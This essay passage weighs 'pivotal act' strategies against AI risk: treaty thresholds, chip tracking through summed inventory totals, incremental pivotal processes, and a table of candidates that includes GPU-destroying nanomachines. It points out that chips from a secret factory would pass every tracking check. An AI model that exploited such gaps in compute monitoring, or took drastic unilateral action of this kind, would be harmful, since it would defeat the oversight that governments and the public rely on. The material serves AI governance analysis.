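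A treaty's success can depend on details that nobody can measure. Suppose 100 governments are considering a ban on dangerous AI research. One will sign whatever the others do, the next will sign once one other has signed, the next once two others have, and so on. All 100 end up signing. But if the second government wants two others to sign first instead of one, the first government signs and nobody follows. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described this effect in 1978 with a crowd of possible rioters. To certify that the treaty will succeed, a checker would need to know how many others must sign before each government will, and governments have reasons to hide this. Publishing the certificate might also change the outcome, since a government that read a proof that everyone would sign could hold out for concessions.

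Checkers can certify some parts of such a plan. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* suggests that certain advanced chips might go only to closely monitored cloud providers. Inspectors could track these chips with something like the branch totals in a spanning tree. Each data centre counts its chips, each country adds up its data centres' counts, and the world total has to match the number the factories shipped. This would reveal missing chips if the counts were honest. But chips from a secret factory would appear in none of the totals, so every check would still pass.

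*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* argues for reaching a safer world through many acts by many people and institutions, instead of one large act. This takes more coordination, but its author thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks. It also reduces the need for a certificate, because people can correct a law or an inspection scheme after seeing how it works. But correction takes time, and Yudkowsky expects there to be little time once the first developers can build a dangerous AI. Such a plan also has to keep working, much as governments would have to continue stratospheric aerosol injection for decades.

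No candidate has a clear yes in every column:

| Candidate | Exact claim? | Feasible certificate? | Good enough model? | Ends the acute danger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of a fixed theorem | Yes | Yes, if someone finds a proof | Yes, since only the checker is physical | No known theorem would |
| Open Agency Architecture | Not yet | Not at this scale | Not yet | Depends on the act it checks |
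| Verified software and infrastructure | Yes, for many components | Yes, for many components | Often, under stated assumptions | No, but it may reduce the harm |
| Molecular simulator | Yes for the program, not for what people build with it | Perhaps for small volumes and short times | Fairly good for atoms, poor for the surroundings | Only if many later steps succeed |
| Nanomachines that destroy GPUs | No | None known | No | Probably, while no new GPUs appear |
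| Plans that depend on people's reactions | Only for some parts | Only for some parts | No | Possibly |
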